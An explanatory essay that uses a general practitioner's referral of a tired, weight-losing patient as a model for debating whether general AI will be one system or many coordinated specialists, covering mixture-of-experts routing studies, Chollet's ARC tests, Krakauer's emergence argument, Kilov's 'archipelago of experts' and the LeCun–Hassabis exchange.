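# Human expertise as a model for general AI: one system or many specialists

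## What counts as one system, and how a general practice works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. There are competing definitions, and in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) describes how the meaning shifted after companies adopted the term from a small research community. He also distinguishes the range of tasks a system can handle from how well it handles them, which people often conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate.

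No human expert is good at everything. A heart surgeon may know little about tax law or even skin disease, and would usually send those problems to someone else. People usually picture AGI as one system that can do everything, but a collection of specialists might be general too, provided that something decides which specialist gets which problem. Medicine already works this way, with general practitioners making most of those decisions.

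### What a general practitioner does

A general practitioner (GP) is the doctor a patient sees first, whatever the complaint. Suppose a 55-year-old woman tells her GP that she has been tired for months, has lost weight without trying, and feels low.

Doctors call a patient "undifferentiated" when nobody has yet sorted their complaint. A fourth-year student in *Understanding of ‘generalist medical practice’ in South African medical schools* described the GP's job as seeing undifferentiated patients, managing the minor ailments and referring the rest. Patients cannot do this sorting themselves, because to pick the right specialist they would need to know roughly what is wrong with them.

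The GP forms hypotheses from evidence that is weak at first. *The differential diagnosis of tiredness* (Stadje, Dornieden and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 26 studies of tired patients in primary care. The pooled estimates were 18.5% for depression, 4.3% for serious physical disease and 0.6% for cancer. In the studies with a comparison group, physical disease was just as common among people who weren't tired, so tiredness alone barely changes the odds of it.

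The likely causes of unexpected weight loss depend on the patient's age and sex. Withrow, Oke and colleagues (2022), in *Serious disease risk among patients with unexpected weight loss*, followed 70,193 British patients for a year and counted new cases of twelve serious diseases. Among women under 60, depression was the most common (3.74%), followed by thyroid disorders (2.34%) and diabetes (0.67%). For a man of 65, cancer would come first (3.79%). No disease reached 6% in any age and sex group. The GP therefore starts with a list of individually unlikely diseases that belong to several specialties.

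Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands produce too little of certain hormones, could explain all three of the woman's symptoms. *Neuropsychiatric Manifestation of Addison's Disease* lists weakness and weight loss among the usual symptoms and reports a patient who was first diagnosed with depression because of disturbed sleep and mood. The disease affects 40 to 140 people in a million. *Delay in Diagnosis of Addison's Disease* (Bhattacharya, Blackbourn and Yadav, 2026) reports that fewer than half of patients with adrenal insufficiency get the diagnosis within six months of their first symptoms, and a fifth wait more than five years. A psychiatrist who looked at the woman's mood and a gastroenterologist who looked at her weight could each do competent work and still miss the disease.

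The GP now decides whether to treat or refer. For weight loss, Withrow and colleagues suggest screening for diabetes, thyroid trouble, depression and dementia, depending on age and sex. If the results explain everything and the treatment is routine, the GP treats. Otherwise the GP refers the patient, and choosing where involves more than matching a symptom to a specialty. *Competency lists for urban general practitioners/family physicians using the modified Delphi method* includes knowing what nearby institutions do and fitting the referral to the patient's other illnesses, finances and transport.

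Say the woman's blood tests show low sodium, which can accompany Addison's disease. The GP writes to an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones, with the test results, how much weight she has lost and over how long, what the GP has ruled out, and the question the GP wants answered. The endocrinologist receives a much narrower problem than the one the patient brought to the GP.

Each specialist's reply covers part of the case. A psychiatrist may recommend an antidepressant, while the endocrinologist wants to replace hormones first and see whether the patient's mood improves. Someone has to reconcile the two recommendations, and the same competency list makes the GP responsible for integrating care that specialists deliver in fragments.

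The GP then keeps seeing the patient. This matters because up to 25% of people with unexpected weight loss still have no diagnosis to explain it after extended follow-up, according to *Prioritising primary care patients with unexpected weight loss for cancer investigation*. Those patients belong to no specialty. *The clinical roles of generalists in Japan* counts such uncertain cases as a core part of the generalist's own expertise. That would mean the GP does more than direct patients to specialists, though how much general ability the job needs is open to dispute.

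### Kinds of AI arrangement

AI systems divide up work in several ways, some much looser than others. The tightest arrangement is a single model, which is one trained network with one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), used without other models. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes training and serving one "monolithic" model as typical practice, even for an application that only needs code or mathematics.

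A mixture of experts is also one network, but each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only some of the network's blocks of weights.

A router is software that reads each request and sends it to one of several separately trained models. It does what a GP does when referring a patient, but it usually has no further role, so the chosen model's answer goes straight to the user.

An orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to models or to tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and combines the results. It is often a language model inside a harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. Musser notes that today's language models can already call on other computational modules where they are weak. The same model may therefore work alone on one task and act as an orchestrator on another.

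The loosest arrangement is an open network of agents with different owners, where an agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps. The agents can pass work to one another, and no single referrer oversees the whole network. A router resembles a reception desk, while an open network is closer to an entire health system, including private clinics, insurers and laboratories.

A composed system is a set of models, tools or agents that together handle tasks none of them handles alone. Routers with their models, orchestrators with their tools, and open networks are all composed systems. A mixture of experts may also be one, depending on what its "experts" are.

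### Why a mixture of experts is not a panel of specialists

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give a clear account of the mechanism. Their model, Mixtral, has 32 layers, and each layer contains eight blocks, the "experts". A small router in each layer picks two of the eight for every token:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{8}G(x)_i\,E_i(x),\qquad G(x)=\mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{Top2}(x\cdot W_g))$$

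Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the layer. Multiplying it by the router's weights $W_g$ yields eight scores. Top2 keeps the two highest, and Softmax converts them into shares that add up to one. The layer's output $y$ is the sum of the two chosen blocks' outputs $E_i(x)$, each weighted by its share. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token. Developers choose this design mainly because it reduces computation.

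Mixtral makes 32,000 of these choices when it processes a text of 1,000 tokens. While a GP refers a whole patient to another doctor, each router sends a single token, which may be only part of a word, to two blocks of the network. The model combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer, where another router chooses again.

Jiang and colleagues looked for blocks that specialized in particular fields, but found almost identical patterns of block use for physics and computing papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts. Indentation in computer code, however, consistently went to the same blocks.

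In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe hundreds of blocks, using the texts on which each block contributed most. A second model then tested the descriptions on new examples. Typical blocks performed narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. A few looked more like field specialists, including one that worked mostly on patents and legal documents. The team didn't have enough computing power to study the largest models.

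*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found less clear-cut specialisation. For each block, the study took the 20 features of the text that best predicted the block's use and grouped them by meaning. A block devoted to one field should yield one group. The average was 11.3 groups in one model and 10.8 in another, against about 16.6 by chance. One cause may be that training penalises uneven use of the blocks. If a training batch is full of medical text, the penalty pushes the medical tokens to spread across all the blocks.

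The two studies reach different conclusions about how coherent a block is. Their methods probably explain some of the difference, since looking at the texts on which a block contributes most will tend to reveal its main function and miss the minor ones. Neither study supports the idea that one block handles medicine and another handles law.

Subject matter still affects routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that a router is a simple linear map, so tokens with similar internal representations must go to similar blocks. Texts from different fields do tend to use different blocks, but this sorting comes from how the network represents text, and the patterns are hard for people to interpret. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined individual neurons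 in six models and selected the most important 6.25% for each field. Two samples of text from the same field shared 58–74% of those neurons, while samples from different fields shared 15–24%. The specialised neurons are spread across blocks that serve several fields, but some blocks hold more than their share of a field's neurons, and the router sends them text from that field more often.

This leaning has practical uses. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports that further training the blocks most relevant to a field works better than training the same number of randomly chosen blocks, most clearly in mathematics and medicine.

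A better test of whether the blocks form a panel of specialists is to remove most of them. A hospital's heart clinic can keep treating patients if the dermatologists leave. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the quarter of blocks most relevant to a subject and tested the model on exam questions in that subject. An ordinary mixture of experts lost about 10 percentage points, and about 15 when only an eighth of the blocks remained. The team then trained a second model of the same size with an added rule that all the tokens in a document must draw on a shared pool of blocks. That model lost about 1 point with a quarter of its blocks and 3 with an eighth, and its groups of blocks corresponded to subjects such as mathematics and code. One network can therefore contain subject specialists, but in this experiment they appeared only when the training rule favored them. The standard design is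 a single model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

### Four senses of "one system"

The phrase "one system" can refer to one set of weights, one controlling process that decides what happens next, one product that a user deals with, or one owner. An AI often counts as one system in some of these senses but not in others.

| Arrangement | One set of weights | One controlling process | One product | One owner |
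|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Router over several models | No | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Orchestrator with tools | Not if it calls other models | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Open network of agents | Rarely | No | Rarely | No |

A chat service whose router chooses among four models has four sets of weights, but one process does the routing and the customer sees one product. If the company rents two of the models from a competitor, the service also has more than one owner behind it, and the customer may never notice. Conversely, many firms could each run a copy of the same model and let the copies trade with one another. There would then be one set of weights but many owners, processes and products.

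The woman's medical care is just as mixed. Her GP coordinates it, and she may think of it as one health service, but the GP, the endocrinologist and the psychiatrist trained separately and may have different employers. Similarly, a prediction that AGI will be "one system" because one company will sell it could hold even if the product contains many specialist models. It therefore doesn't settle the dispute about specialists, which is mostly about weights and control.

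### The positions and what divides them

Four positions recur in that dispute. Two are about what intelligence is. Some people think it means reusing a few ideas across many problems, so having many skills, however useful, is something else. Others think human intelligence is itself a collection of specialist skills, so a collection of specialist systems could be general in the same way people are. The other two positions are forecasts. One is that general capability will come from many cooperating systems. The other is that one general model will absorb the specialists, leaving no specialists to refer problems to. A person can hold either view of intelligence with either forecast.

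Which combination looks best depends on four questions:

- How far does human expertise carry over to new problems?
- How much general ability does the referrer need, whether it is a doctor or a router?
- Do composed systems outperform single models when researchers measure both?
- If a composed system does match people across most cognitive tasks, does its capability count as general intelligence?

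## The case that intelligence means reusing a few ideas, not owning many skills

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that having a vast number of skills doesn't make a language model intelligent. They start from the physics idea of coarse-graining, which means replacing many details with a few variables that still predict what matters.

Krakauer and colleagues give the example of water flowing through a pipe. A physicist could track the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics ignores the molecules and predicts the flow from a few bulk properties, such as pressure and total mass. They call this kind of description an effective theory, and they consider a property emergent only if it makes such a theory possible. Engineers rely on emergence in this sense when they design a bridge without using quantum mechanics.

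AI researchers, by contrast, usually use "emergence" to mean skills that appear suddenly as models grow. In one well-known case, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Some of these jumps turn into smooth curves when researchers give partial credit. But Krakauer and colleagues mainly object that researchers can't tell from a jump in the score what changed inside the model. A half-written program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop, but nobody would call that emergence.

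### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues reserve the term "emergent capability" for cases where a system's success at a task comes with a new coarse-grained internal representation. A possible case is OthelloGPT, a network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of legal moves. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues consider even this case uncertain. A later analysis described the representation as a "bag of heuristics", and there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict moves.

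"Emergent intelligence" also requires the system to use its coarse-grainings on a broad range of problems. People do this by analogy, taking an idea that solved one problem and changing it slightly to solve another. Krakauer and colleagues' example is the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electrostatics, sound and electromagnetism.

The law is easiest to see with sound. Suppose a small loudspeaker sends out sound evenly in all directions with total power $P$. At distance $r$ the sound has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi r^2$, so the intensity $I$, the power that reaches each unit of area, is

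$$I=\frac{P}{4\pi r^2}$$

At twice the distance the sphere has four times the area, and each unit of area receives a quarter of the power. The forces between two masses and between two electric charges follow the same pattern:

$$F_{\text{gravity}}=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},\qquad F_{\text{electric}}=k\,\frac{q_1q_2}{r^2}$$

Here $G$ and $k$ are constants, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the charges. A physicist can picture a mass or a charge in place of the loudspeaker, with its influence spreading over the same growing sphere. The idea needs only small changes, such as allowing for the fact that charges, unlike masses, can repel each other. Someone who understands where the square comes from can also work out when it won't apply. For example, ripples on a pond spread out in a circle, whose circumference grows in proportion to $r$, so their energy thins out as $1/r$.

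Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less," which means using a modest set of ideas to explain an ever larger number of phenomena. Doing "more with more" means adding another idea for each new phenomenon. A student who memorized separate formulas for sound, gravity and electricity would do just as well on those three topics but wouldn't know how to approach the pond problem.

A pocket calculator can do many things because it contains many efficient methods, including CORDIC, which computes sines through a series of small rotations. An engineer who understands CORDIC can adapt it to compute logarithms, but the calculator cannot make that change or draw an analogy between any two of its methods.

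Calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for over a century, and Krakauer and colleagues expect language models to overtake people at many other tasks in the same way. They deny that this would amount to intelligence, because a gifted mathematician isn't "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". Mathematicians are often rather bad at calculating, but they are good at seeing when problems that look different have the same structure.

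Krakauer and colleagues conclude that emergent intelligence in language models is unproven, but they don't rule it out. They cite research by the AI company Anthropic that found extremely complex mechanisms behind a model's answers even in simple contexts. They also cite evidence in favor of emergent intelligence, such as models trained on text that could predict how physical systems would change over time without further training.

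### Instruction in place of training

People can pass on a compact idea in a few words. Krakauer and colleagues point out that nobody teaches mathematics by sharing the strengths of their synapses. Their most specific evidence comes from *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024), a study of neurons recorded in people with epilepsy.

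The patients saw one of four images at a time, pressed a left or right button, and learned whether they were right. Every 15 to 32 trials, all four correct answers reversed without warning. A patient who had grasped this pattern could switch all four answers after one mistake, while other patients had to relearn the images one at a time.

When patients made this inference, activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, represented the current rule separately from the image on the screen. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the rule from neural activity in some conditions and tested it on others. It beat chance only in sessions when patients made the inference. This is coarse-graining in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, since one variable (which rule applies now) stands in for four separate changes.

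After the first session, the researchers explained the hidden pattern during a break that averaged about four minutes. Courellis (2025), in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, divides twelve of the patients into three groups. Three patients had already worked out the pattern on their own. Five began to make the inference after the explanation, and their hippocampal activity took on a similar structure. The other four heard the same explanation but never made the inference, and their hippocampal activity never showed that structure.

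Krakauer and colleagues contrast these minutes with the laborious training that monkeys need. The study of patients didn't include monkeys, so the evidence about them comes from other work. For example, an abstract in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) reports the same kind of structure in monkeys that had learned a reversal task.

The human evidence is also less clear-cut than it sounds. The press release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought* (2024), describes volunteers who learned the rules "only via verbal instruction". But the patients had already practised for a whole session, typically about 19 minutes, and the second session used new images whose answers they had to learn by trial and error. Because every patient received the explanation, we can't tell how many of the five would have learned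 the rules through practice alone. The study makes it plausible that a few sentences can replace a lot of training, but the evidence for this comes from very few people.

Krakauer and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that this effect of instruction "has yet to be demonstrated in an LLM". They meant that no one had shown that an instruction creates a compact representation inside the model, which then guides its answers. They weren't denying that language models follow instructions, which happens constantly.

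Artificial networks can also acquire such representations through training. The same 2019 abstract reports a similar structure in a simulated network. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* describes a network that learned a structure common to many spatial environments. The language model GPT-2, without that training, did not have this structure. Both networks that acquired a structure learned the way the monkeys did, so neither result addresses the point made by Krakauer and colleagues.

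Researchers could test this directly by giving a language model the reversal task with the explanation in its prompt, keeping the weights fixed. They would train a classifier to decode the rule from the model's activity on some items, then check whether it could also decode the rule on others. Repeating the test without the explanation would provide the comparison that the patient study lacked.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

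Krakauer and colleagues cite François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, as holding a similar view of intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" skill at any given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. When a person plays chess well, it is reasonable to infer general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it. That inference fails for a program whose designers supplied the chess. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, his formula is

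$$\text{intelligence}=\underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{value}\times\text{skill}\times\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

"Value" is how much people care about the task. Each term in the fraction is measured relative to the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting knowledge accounts for. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during practice. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that is still missing given both the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles every practice case.

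Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.4, its score is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. If the second needs 0.9, its score is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. A system that starts with the complete solution scores zero, however skilled it is, because it has nothing left to generalize.

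Chollet illustrates generalization with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "positive numbers are true", but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly.

This is in some tension with the view of Krakauer and colleagues, who put great weight on compression, because here the more compressed account of the past was worse at predicting the future. The two views are compatible if a compact idea must also cover problems that haven't come up yet. The inverse square law meets that requirement because the reasoning behind it also works for the pond.

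There is no general method for finding the length of the shortest program, so the formula can't be applied directly. Chollet's practical substitute is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the first of the tests now known as ARC-AGI. It contains 1,000 puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and the matching output grid. The largest shape might turn red in every example, while the others stay the same. The test-taker then gets a new input and has three attempts to construct the whole output, with no partial credit.

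The design tries to control the terms of the formula. The puzzles need only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared, so people and machines should start with similar priors. Giving only a handful of examples limits experience. The evaluation puzzles are meant to be new to both the system and its developers, which makes it hard to prepare the answers in advance.

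The score is the proportion of puzzles solved, with no adjustment for a system's prior knowledge. Chollet recommended against using such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and a language model trained on a large part of the internet surely has more. The score also doesn't measure efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. However, the survey compared costs, while Chollet's main formula is based on information and leaves out the cost of computation.

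*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was a response to systems that beat the first by using more computing power. It also raises the more basic worry that the tests may measure a talent for one kind of abstract puzzle. Chollet himself wrote that a good benchmark should establish how well success on it predicts success at real tasks.

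### A description or a standard

Krakauer and colleagues make a testable claim about how people think, but they also propose a standard for using the word "intelligence", which evidence couldn't refute. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, accepts the inverse square law as a genuine case of emergent intelligence but objects that the standard excludes most intelligent human action. The objection is serious if Krakauer and colleagues are describing ordinary human intelligence, and they do write that emergent intelligence is "clearly a feature of human reasoning". They could defend the standard alone, but then they could no longer assume that most people meet it, and their contrast between people and language models would be much weaker.

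Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as a useful target for research and doesn't claim it is the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

Chollet also treats generality as a matter of degree, in people as well as in machines. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points. When asked to find the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of thumb, although only the goal has changed.

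A composed system could meet Krakauer and colleagues' standard in principle. They object that nothing connects the calculator's functions, which has little to do with how many networks a system contains. Their examples of emergence include insect colonies and flocks of birds, although they don't call these intelligent. Kilov's proposed collection of specialists would not meet the standard, because he defines the collection as having no shared representations.

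Other collections of specialists might pass the test. For example, specialists in sound, gravity and electricity might all draw on one model of how things spread through space. If someone extended that model to two dimensions, all three could use the change. If they were unconnected specialists behind a router, someone would have to retrain each one. A common message format wouldn't be enough, since programs can exchange messages without using any of the same ideas. A system would also pass if the shared model sat entirely inside an orchestrator that adapted it for each tool, but mainly because the system contained one capable generalist.

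Under Chollet's definition, only the system that learns counts as intelligent, not the "skill program" it produces. A panel of finished specialists is a set of skill programs, so adding more of them wouldn't make it intelligent. To qualify, a system made of specialists would need some way to produce a new specialist from a few examples when no existing one fits the problem.

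## The case that human intelligence is itself a collection of specialist skills

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell contrast people, who reuse a few ideas, with machines that pile up separate skills. Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks they have people wrong. In *Emergence is Overrated* he argues that a human expert's ability is mostly a pile of separate skills too. His argument has four steps:

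1. Human expertise consists mostly of patterns that the expert has stored for one narrow field. It rarely comes from principles that work across many fields.
2. We call this expertise intelligence.
3. Consistency requires us to say the same of machines that work in the same way.
4. A machine with enough narrow specialists, an "archipelago of experts", would therefore be a general intelligence.

Kilov imagines a system of millions of modules. One diagnoses diseases of the retina, another plans supply chains, another reads legal documents, and each is the best in its field. The modules share no principles, and only "tenuous bridges" connect them. He thinks this system would be intelligent even though it would not meet Krakauer and colleagues' standard.

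He also thinks today's language models already work this way, as vast collections of patterns and rules of thumb. The islands could therefore be separate models or parts of a single one, and someone could accept the whole argument without preferring composed systems.

### Why experts are narrow

In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, Kilov (2020) compared experts to brittle software, which seems reliable until it receives unusual data or its surroundings change slightly. He cited studies of surgeons, air-traffic controllers, chess players and others to argue that expert skill carries over poorly even to similar fields. Experts also struggle when the rules of their own field change, and beginners sometimes adapt better.

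Experts can look adaptable despite this brittleness because they turn unfamiliar situations into ones they recognize from practice. Kilov's example is Rubik's cube, which has 43 quintillion possible arrangements. The fastest solvers use only 78 to 109 memorized sequences of moves. These are enough because a sequence can change a few pieces and leave the rest alone, which lets solvers turn an unfamiliar arrangement into a familiar one.

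In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov explains the narrowness of expert skills by comparing a pocketknife with a corkscrew. A pocketknife can open a bottle of wine, but a corkscrew does it better and is useless for almost everything else. Skills become more specialized, like the corkscrew, as competition gets harder. Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, could beat an amateur with any opening, but against an equal he has far fewer good choices, so he needs more specialized knowledge.

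The comparison explains why the best performers are narrow, but it doesn't show that ordinary competence is. Most of what people do in a day is closer to what a pocketknife does. Kilov points out that many pocketknives include a corkscrew. A pocketknife with enough attachments would be rather like his archipelago, except that a person chooses which attachment to open.

Creative scientists look like an exception, because some of them make one discovery after another. Kilov appeals to a theory on which creative people produce many ideas without knowing which will succeed, then keep the few that do. A run of successes could then be partly luck. He asks us to imagine 10,000 people who each flip a fair coin 20 times, and estimates that about ten of them will get 15 or more heads. The correct number is much higher:

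$$10{,}000\times\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\approx 207$$

The error works against him, since lucky runs are about twenty times as common as he supposed. But recognizing a good scientific idea is harder than recognizing that a coin has landed heads. Under the theory, someone still has to come up with untried ideas and judge them, and Kilov doesn't explain how the archipelago would do either across fields.

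Kilov doesn't claim that all skill is narrow. He gave reading as a skill that generalizes, since a philosopher can read a novel about as well as a philosophy paper, although he suspected he would struggle with a physics paper. In the later work he accepts that some transfer between fields is real, including the physicist's use of the inverse square law. He writes that people can learn to apply abstract ideas in new fields, but usually by first learning a good deal about each field.

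### From intelligent skills to general intelligence

This concession weakens the appeal to consistency. People have many stored patterns and some ability to carry ideas across fields, while the archipelago has only the patterns. If that smaller ability is important, people and the archipelago work differently, and we could call people intelligent without saying the same of the archipelago. Most tired patients have a fairly common problem, so a GP who knew only the common patterns would look competent for weeks, until the woman with Addison's disease came in.

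Kilov uses a chess tournament to argue that stored patterns deserve to be called intelligence. In 1998 Garry Kasparov organized a contest in which each player had a computer partner. A month earlier he had beaten one opponent 4–0 in ordinary chess, but with computers handling the tactics they drew 3–3. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's advantage came from pattern recognition and fast calculation, and that it would be absurd to deny that his mastery was intelligent.

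We can learn from the result how Kasparov differed from one strong opponent, but little about the abilities they shared. If both were good strategists, strategy would hardly affect the score, however much chess depends on it. And if Chollet is right about chess players, we may call Kasparov intelligent because of his ability to learn the game, not because of the patterns he learned.

If every expert skill counts as intelligence, then a module that diagnoses retinal disease is intelligent too. But a million such modules would not necessarily make up a general intelligence, because the collection could lack an ability the modules need to work together. For example, ten people who each speak a different language can answer letters in ten languages, but none of them can translate a letter.

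Kilov could reply that "general" only means covering most of the tasks that people can do. By that definition, the islands together count as general, just as the ten people together cover ten languages. But many human tasks need more than one field. The woman's case involved hormones, mood and weight, and a lawsuit over a collapsed bridge involves engineering and law. A million modules form about 500 billion pairs, so nobody could build a separate specialist for each combination. The system needs a way to combine what its existing specialists know, and tenuous bridges between them may not be enough.

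It is also unclear whether a collection of isolated specialist systems is meant to resemble a person or a society. It has far too many specialties to resemble one person, and it lacks the everyday abilities, such as language and reading, that connect a person's skills. A society is a better match for the number of specialties, but it also has schools, managers and general practitioners that train and connect specialists. Neither comparison supports calling isolated specialists general, although either might support calling a better-connected version general.

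### Learning a new trade

A surgeon who can't perform an unfamiliar operation can practice until she can, and if she loses interest in surgery, she can retrain as a teacher. Studies of brittle expertise show that a skill someone has already learned helps little with a different task, but people may still be very good at learning new skills. Kilov himself says that philosophers often do good work in several areas by spending time on new knowledge and skills.

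A fixed collection of modules can't learn new tasks. When someone invents a new game or the government rewrites the tax code, the modules still have only the skills they had before. A larger collection would have fewer gaps, but to avoid them entirely, its designers would have to predict every job anyone might want done.

A better reply is that the collection could train new specialists. When no existing module suits a problem, the system could collect examples or build a simulation, train a new module, test it and add it to the collection. This wouldn't necessarily require deep unifying ideas. Engineers can use much the same method to train one program to recognize tumors and another to recognize birds, and the method contains no theory of either. A collection that grew this way would avoid the objection about new trades but could still be far from the intelligence that Krakauer and colleagues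 describe.

A system made of specialist modules would first have to detect that a problem falls outside their training. This is difficult if the modules are brittle. For example, a module trained on retinal images may give a confident diagnosis for a photograph of the moon. The system would need an independent check, such as a second module that estimates how much a problem differs from the first module's training data.

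New specialists would also take a lot of training, because a new module on an isolated island would share no representations with the others and would have to start from nothing. A car mechanic who starts repairing motorcycles, by contrast, already knows how to read a manual, hold a wrench and ask a colleague for help, even if her knowledge of cars helps less than we would expect. Letting the islands share what they have learned would reduce the training needed, but the system would then look less like the one Kilov describes.

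Most of such a system's generality would be in the part that detects gaps and trains specialists, where Chollet would also look for its intelligence.

### The missing referrer

Kilov doesn't say what would decide which island handles a given problem. In medicine, a GP decides which specialist a patient should see, and one of Kilov's examples shows why this kind of decision can be hard.

Imagine a drive of 250 km from Canberra to Sydney during which you want to take 100 evenly spaced photos, starting in Canberra and finishing in Sydney. Many people divide 250 by 100 and get 2.5 km. But 100 photos have only 99 gaps between them, so the right answer is

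$$\frac{250}{100-1}\approx 2.53\text{ km}$$

Someone who stopped every 2.5 km would take the last photo 2.5 km short of Sydney. Kilov suggests that a fence builder might get this right, because working out how many posts to buy is the same problem. He uses the example to argue that critical thinking is often less useful than recognizing what kind of problem you have, which takes knowledge of the subject.

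Suppose the archipelago receives this question. Because it mentions a road trip and a camera, a referrer that goes by topic would send it to the travel or photography module, but the pattern that solves it is in the fencing module. To send it there, the referrer would have to recognize that two problems about different things have the same structure. Krakauer and colleagues regard this kind of analogy as a mark of intelligence. The archipelago therefore seems to need a central ability to recognize such analogies, which Kilov hoped to do without.

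He has a fairly good answer, which is that referring could be one more specialist skill, built from millions of examples of which specialist each problem went to and how it turned out. A referrer with enough examples might have seen photo questions before and know to treat them as fencing questions. The system would no longer be a set of isolated islands, because the referrer would connect them all, but it could still lack unifying principles. Whether such a referrer could cope with an unfamiliar problem is an empirical question.

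The system could instead have no referrer and let every module determine whether it can help. This works only if each module accurately detects which problems it can solve. If each of a million modules wrongly accepted one problem in a thousand, about 1,000 modules would wrongly accept each problem. Someone would then have to choose among them, which outsiders can't always do. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, uses "cognitive islands" for fields in which only an expert can tell who the experts are.

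### Whether people are general at all

The computer scientist Yann LeCun also thinks that human intelligence is specialized, but he draws a different conclusion, that AGI is a misnomer. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him making this argument in a talk in Paris. He repeated it more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered him on X.

"There is no such thing as general intelligence," LeCun said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that our own apparent generality is an illusion. His example was chess, at which he said humans "suck". Playing well requires searching a huge tree of possible moves. Computers have enough memory for that and we don't, so they beat us easily.

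Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he thinks a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and the large models behind today's AI to be approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program because it never runs out of memory.

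Hassabis accepted that Carlsen, with limited memory and time, may not play chess perfectly. He was more impressed that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors responded at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They take "universal" to mean acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate, and "general", as Hassabis uses it, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that people are neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, it has limited memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

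Humans can certainly solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to every setting of 40 switches has to cover $2^{40}$ settings, or about 1.1 trillion. Nearly all such rules have no pattern, so knowing one means storing about a trillion separate answers. No person could do that, but no person has a reason to, and no learning method could find a shortcut that doesn't exist. Our failure at patternless problems is therefore weak evidence that we are narrow in any sense that matters to us.

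Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the opposite weakness. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, since it can run any program that fits in its memory, but nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. General intelligence depends on how much a system can learn with the time and data it has. His point about inventing chess is better evidence because it concerns things people have done, though it is evidence about humanity more than about any one person. Many specialists designed the 747 together, and they would fit rather well into an archipelago, provided that someone coordinated them.

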